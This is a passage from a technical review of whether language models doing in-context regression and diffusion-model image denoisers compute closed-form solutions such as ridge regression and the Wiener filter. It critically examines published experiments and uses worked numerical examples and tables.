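where K contains the kernel's value for every pair of examples and k* its value for the new input and each example. If the kernel is the inner product of two inputs, this is the second closed form of ridge regression given in the introduction. Other kernels give nonlinear predictions, still without any iteration.

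The main experiments tested three Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on prompts with up to 49 examples. The models' errors were generally close to those of the formula and well below those of a rule that copies the output of the nearest example. The two larger models did better than the smallest.

These comparisons are less demanding than they seem. Akata and colleagues give both the functions and the noise a variance of 0.001. A model that always predicted zero would have an average absolute error of 0.036, and one that predicted the function exactly would still have an error of 0.025 from the noise alone. The nearest-neighbour rule copies an example's noise along with its value, so its expected error is at least 0.036. A model could therefore beat this rule by predicting values close to the average output, without learning the shape of the function.

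The researchers also asked which kernel best explained the models' predictions. On functions of a single input, the predictions were most probable under a kernel for rough functions, even when the true functions were smooth. But predictions computed from the formula with a smooth kernel also appeared more probable under the rough one, which the researchers attribute to the rough kernel's wider range of plausible outputs. Because the measure failed to identify a known closed-form solution, it cannot show which one a language model resembles. After a correction, the models' predictions were still more probable under kernels in which correlations fade over short distances.

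*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) made a similar comparison on classification. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat correlated more strongly with those of a nearest-neighbour method than with those of another baseline, abbreviated LR.

### Looking inside the models

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) intervened on language models given numerical examples of off-by-one addition, in which each answer is one more than the correct sum (1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5). The study used path patching, which replaces the signals passing along chosen connections, to find the attention heads that matter for the task. In Llama-3 8B, these included "function induction" heads in layers 23 and 26 and heads that attend to the previous token in layers 21 to 24. Results in Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B were consistent with this.

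The task resembles estimating an intercept, because the model must infer a constant to add to the sum. But one exact example is enough to find that constant, so the model does not need to combine examples as least squares does.

An informal blog study, *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, examined the internals of Llama-3-8B while it performed regression on a strongly nonlinear function of four inputs. With 25 examples in the prompt, the model beat all the standard regression methods on about half of 100 test prompts.

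The study then compared, at each layer, the probabilities the model gave to the answers from different methods, for example nearest neighbours and linear regression. The relative probabilities changed sharply around layers 27 to 31, close to the end of the network. This shows when the model settles on an output, but gives little evidence about the method it uses. The comparison also depends on exact tokens, so an answer of 312 can get a low probability even if the model gives 313 a high one. Probes for signs of particular regression methods gave no clear result either.

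The post suggests that success on nonlinear problems hints at internal optimisation, because such problems have no closed-form solution. The Gaussian-process formula is a counterexample, since it solves nonlinear regression problems in closed form. The post ends by acknowledging that it found no clear evidence of optimisation.

None of these studies tested whether a language model internally computes the intermediate quantities of a closed-form regression solution. Vacareanu and colleagues tested only accuracy. Akata and colleagues compared outputs with a closed-form solution, and the blog study compared a model's preferences with the answers from several methods.

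It would be better to start with linear problems on which the candidate methods respond differently to a small change in the data. In the three-point example, when the first output is raised from 2 to 3, the OLS prediction for an input of 4 rises from 6.571 to 6.857 without an intercept and falls from 6.333 to 5.667 with one, while the nearest-neighbour prediction stays at 5. If a language model's predictions followed one of these patterns over many prompts, researchers would know which slope to probe for and intervene on. The probe might need more than one direction, since GPT-J represents numbers partly as points on circles.

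## Image denoisers and the optimal linear filter

Removing noise from an image is also a regression problem, with the pixels of the noisy image as inputs and the pixels of the clean one as outputs. Training examples are easy to make by adding noise to clean images. But a denoiser receives only one noisy image at a time, with no solved examples in a prompt, so it has to store what it learns about images in its parameters.

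### The Wiener filter

Suppose the clean images have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and every pixel receives independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The noisy pixels then have the covariance matrix Σ + σ²I, because the noise adds variance but no correlation. The covariance between clean and noisy pixels is still Σ. Least squares multiplies the second matrix by the inverse of the first, so the best linear denoiser is

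D(x) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ).

Engineers call this the Wiener filter. Li, Dai and Qu (2024), in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, prove that it is the best linear denoiser for any distribution of images. If the images are Gaussian, no nonlinear denoiser does better. This follows from the general ridge formula in the introduction, with the clean image as the unknown weights and the identity matrix as X, so that each noisy pixel is a direct measurement of one weight.

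Along a principal direction in which the images have variance v, the filter multiplies the noisy image's deviation from the mean by v/(v + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight along a direction with singular value s by a factor of the same form, s²/(s² + λ), with the ridge penalty λ in place of the noise variance.

Suppose each image has two neighbouring pixels, each with a variance of 5, and the covariance between them is 4. Their average brightness is the strong direction, with v = 9, and the difference between them is the weak one, with v = 1. The table shows how the filter treats each direction.

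| Noise variance | Strong direction keeps | Weak direction keeps | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on its neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.994 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 50% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the noisy pixels lie 3 and 1 above the mean and the noise variance is 1, the filter returns values 2.3 and 1.3 above the mean. As the noise increases, the filter gives the neighbouring pixel more weight relative to the pixel being estimated.

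### Diffusion models and their ideal denoiser

A diffusion model generates images by repeated denoising. Its network learns to remove noise at many levels and receives the noise level σ as an extra input. To make an image, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, moves part of the way towards that estimate, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels.

A network that minimised its training loss perfectly would compute a softmax-weighted average of the training images, not the Wiener filter. Because the training images form a finite list, the best denoiser is the list predictor that Raventós and colleagues used, with images in place of weight vectors. At low noise it returns the training image closest to the noisy one, so a diffusion model that used it could only reproduce its training set.

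Suppose the training set is two one-pixel images, with values 1 and −1. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so the Wiener filter gives x/(1 + σ²). The list predictor gives tanh(x/σ²).

| σ | Noisy pixel | Wiener filter | List predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.750 | 0.905 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.891 | 1.000 |

The two agree at high noise because a softmax over nearly equal scores is almost linear in the scores, as in the softmax attention heads described earlier. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (Wang and Vastola, 2024) derives this for any finite set of images, if σ is much larger than the spread of the whole set. A trained denoiser should therefore match the Wiener filter at very high noise even if it has memorised its training images.

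### How far the Gaussian formula reaches

Wang and Vastola tested how far below that level the agreement extends, using three pretrained diffusion models, one each for small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), human faces (FFHQ) and animal faces (AFHQv2). They had reported the main finding a year earlier in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application* (2023).

The comparison used scores instead of denoised images. The score, (D(x) − x)/σ², points from the noisy image x towards the denoised estimate D(x). At noise levels σ above 1.08, the Wiener filter's score explained more than 99% of the variance of the network's score in all three models. At lower noise levels, the Wiener filter matched the network less closely, but still better than the list predictor did.

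The 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because at high noise the score is mostly −x/σ², which is the same for every denoiser. Pixel values in these models run from −1 to 1, yet at σ = 10, two denoisers whose estimates differed by 0.5 at every pixel would still have scores that agreed to within about 0.25%. At σ = 1.08, an unexplained 1% allows a difference of about 0.1 per pixel.

A second test avoids this problem. Wang and Vastola started the network and the Wiener filter from the same noise and followed both as they generated an image. The mean squared difference stayed below 0.01 until σ fell to about 1.92 for CIFAR-10 and 4.37 for the two face datasets. The filter's finished images had the same colours, background and layout as the network's but less detail. The early agreement is close enough that the formula can replace the first 15–30% of the sampling steps while maintaining high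 image quality.

The order in which details appear also fits the formula. The estimate along a principal direction changes fastest when the noise variance is close to that direction's variance, so high-variance features such as layout and background appear first.

### Linear approximations of trained denoisers

Li and colleagues worked mainly with faces from FFHQ and measured the difference between denoised images directly. At ten noise levels from σ = 80 to 0.002, they fitted a linear map to a trained denoiser's outputs, much as Akyürek and colleagues had fitted linear weights to a transformer's predictions. They then compared the denoiser, the fitted map and the Wiener filter:

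- For σ between 20 and 80, both linear maps were within 0.05 of the denoiser, as a root mean square difference per pixel. So was the list predictor.
- For σ between 0.1 and 20, where most of the image content forms, the denoiser was clearly nonlinear and the differences were larger. The linear maps were still much closer to it than the list predictor was.
- For σ below 0.1, both linear maps were again within 0.05.

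The agreement at the lowest noise levels means little, because a denoiser that returned its input unchanged would have an error of only σ. In the middle range, where the comparison is a real test, the Wiener filter describes the network only roughly. This is consistent with Wang and Vastola's 99%, because at σ = 4, for example, the remaining 1% of the score's variance corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 per pixel in the denoised output.

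The fitted map and the Wiener filter, however, differed by less than 0.05 at every noise level. Li and colleagues conclude that diffusion models have an inductive bias, or built-in preference, towards the Gaussian structure of their data. But any denoiser that is close to optimal would give this result. An optimal denoiser's errors are uncorrelated with the noisy image, so the best linear fit to its outputs is the same as the best linear fit to the clean images, and that fit is the Wiener filter. In the one-pixel example with σ = 1, the optimal denoiser tanh(x) is far from linear, but its best linear approximation is exactly the Wiener filter, x/2.

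Better evidence for the preference comes from how the denoiser's own distance from the Wiener filter changes with training. Li and colleagues trained 64-million-parameter networks on training sets ranging from 68 faces to 70,000. At intermediate noise levels, the denoisers came closer to the filter as the training set grew. With 1,094 faces, smaller networks were closer to it than larger ones. The largest network approached the filter during the first 841 passes through the data, then moved away as it began to memorise the faces.

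Transformers trained on lists of regression problems behaved similarly. With long lists they learned ridge regression, and with some short lists they learned it temporarily before moving to a different solution. Ridge regression was the best predictor for the distribution those problems were drawn from, but the best denoiser for real faces is nonlinear. More training images should bring a network closer to that denoiser, and closer to the Wiener filter only to the extent that the two are similar.

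### Why each pixel depends on its neighbours

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the formula with a network's sensitivity field, which records how much each input pixel affects a given output pixel. For a linear denoiser, the field is a row of the filter's matrix. In the two-pixel example with a noise variance of 1, the first pixel's field is (0.7, 0.2).

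The networks trained on CIFAR-10 were a U-Net, which is a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions, and a transformer whose attention can reach every part of the image. Throughout 1,000 denoising steps, their fields for the central pixel resembled each other and the Wiener filter's, which are broad at high noise and shrink to the pixel itself as the noise falls. This comparison was visual and averaged over 32 samples. On centred faces, a U-Net's fields had more complex shapes that depended on where the pixel was, for example near an eye.

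In the most convincing experiment, Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in a random colour that averaged to zero. This left the mean image unchanged but made the pixels inside the letter correlated. A U-Net trained on these images developed W-shaped sensitivity fields at noise levels where the W was strong enough relative to the noise.

This is an intervention on the training data, and the result matches the formula's prediction. It shows that the network learns which pixels carry information about one another and that convolution does not limit it to nearby pixels. But a good nonlinear denoiser would also use the whole letter to estimate its colour, so the result doesn't show that the network combines those pixels linearly.

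### A nonlinear formula built from patches

A diffusion model that used the Wiener filter could generate only Gaussian images. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) illustrates this with two datasets that look different but have the same mean and covariance. A linear denoiser generates the same images for both.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, instead derived a nonlinear formula for the best denoiser under two restrictions that convolutional networks impose. Each output pixel may depend only on the patch of the input around it, and the same rule must apply everywhere in the image. The formula compares that patch with every patch in the training images, gives similar ones more weight through a softmax, and averages their central pixels. Different parts of an image can then follow different training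 images, which produces a mosaic of training patches.

If the training set consists of two images of two pixels each, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the list predictor can generate only those two images. The Wiener filter generates pairs of equal greys, such as (0.3, 0.3), because it preserves the correlation between the pixels but not their values. The local formula with one-pixel patches treats each pixel separately, so it can also generate (1, −1), which combines values from the training images in a new way.

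Kamb and Ganguli chose the patch size at each noise level to match the trained network. With the best purely convolutional architecture for each of four datasets, their formula predicted individual generated images with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96. For a U-Net with attention on CIFAR-10, the median fell to about 0.77, and attention seemed to assemble the patches into coherent objects.

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024) found that several architectures favor local information, and then proposed a similar patch-based formula in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*. Lukoianov and colleagues built another formula, which uses each pixel's row of the Wiener filter to select the input pixels to compare, then takes a softmax over the training images. Covariance therefore determines which pixels are compared, but the formula's output is nonlinear.

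The table gives Lukoianov and colleagues' average r² between each method's images and those of a U-Net without attention, starting from the same noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Centred faces (CelebA-HQ) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List predictor | −0.549 | 0.400 | 0.187 |
| Wiener filter | 0.408 | 0.818 | 0.469 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.303 | 0.795 | 0.283 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.523 | 0.733 | 0.301 |
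| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.589 | 0.902 | 0.491 |
| Same network, retrained | 0.852 | 0.981 | 0.969 |

Lukoianov and colleagues say that the Wiener filter outperforms the earlier formulas. On CIFAR-10, it has a lower mean squared error than they do, but Niedoba and colleagues' formula has a higher r². The scores are for finished images, so we can't tell from them at which noise levels each formula fails.

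The last row shows how much the formulas leave out. A second network with different starting weights reproduced 97% of the variation in the digits, while the best formula reproduced about half. Digits are nearly black and white, so their pixel values are far from Gaussian. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) adds that real images contain higher-order and longer-range dependencies than pairwise pixel correlations imply.

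Kamb and Ganguli's formula scores 0.303 on CIFAR-10 here, compared with a median of 0.95 in their own tests. The two groups used different networks and summarised the scores differently, so neither result refutes the other. But a formula can evidently predict one convolutional network well and another poorly.

### Looking inside a denoiser

All these comparisons use only the network's inputs and outputs. They do not locate Σ or (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ in any layer, and a denoiser could match the Wiener filter perfectly without computing either. For a given σ, the filter's matrix Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ is the same for every image, so training could store that product directly in the parameters, as it does with the constant matrix in a single layer of linear attention.

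However, the noise level varies, and the filter has to adjust to it. A network that follows the formula must multiply the image's component along each principal direction by v/(v + σ²), either exactly or approximately. Researchers could look for these components at successive layers, before and after the multiplication, and then change one. In the two-pixel example with a noise variance of 1, raising the strong component by 1 before the multiplication should raise it by 0.9 in the output, while raising the weak component by 1 should raise it by 0.5.

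They could also give the network a false value of σ. For pixels at 3 and 1, raising the stated noise variance from its true value of 1 to 9 should change the filter's output from (2.3, 1.3) to (1.1, 0.9). Tracing which layers cause that change would show where the network uses the noise level.

In *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, Loos and Linhardt (2025) compared the similarity and size of activations across positions in the image generator Stable Diffusion. They found that intermediate layers encode position in the image. They also found unusually similar activations in the corners and some abnormally large ones. A network needs positional information to treat an eye differently from a cheek, as the Wiener filter for centred faces does, but it could use the same information in many other ways.
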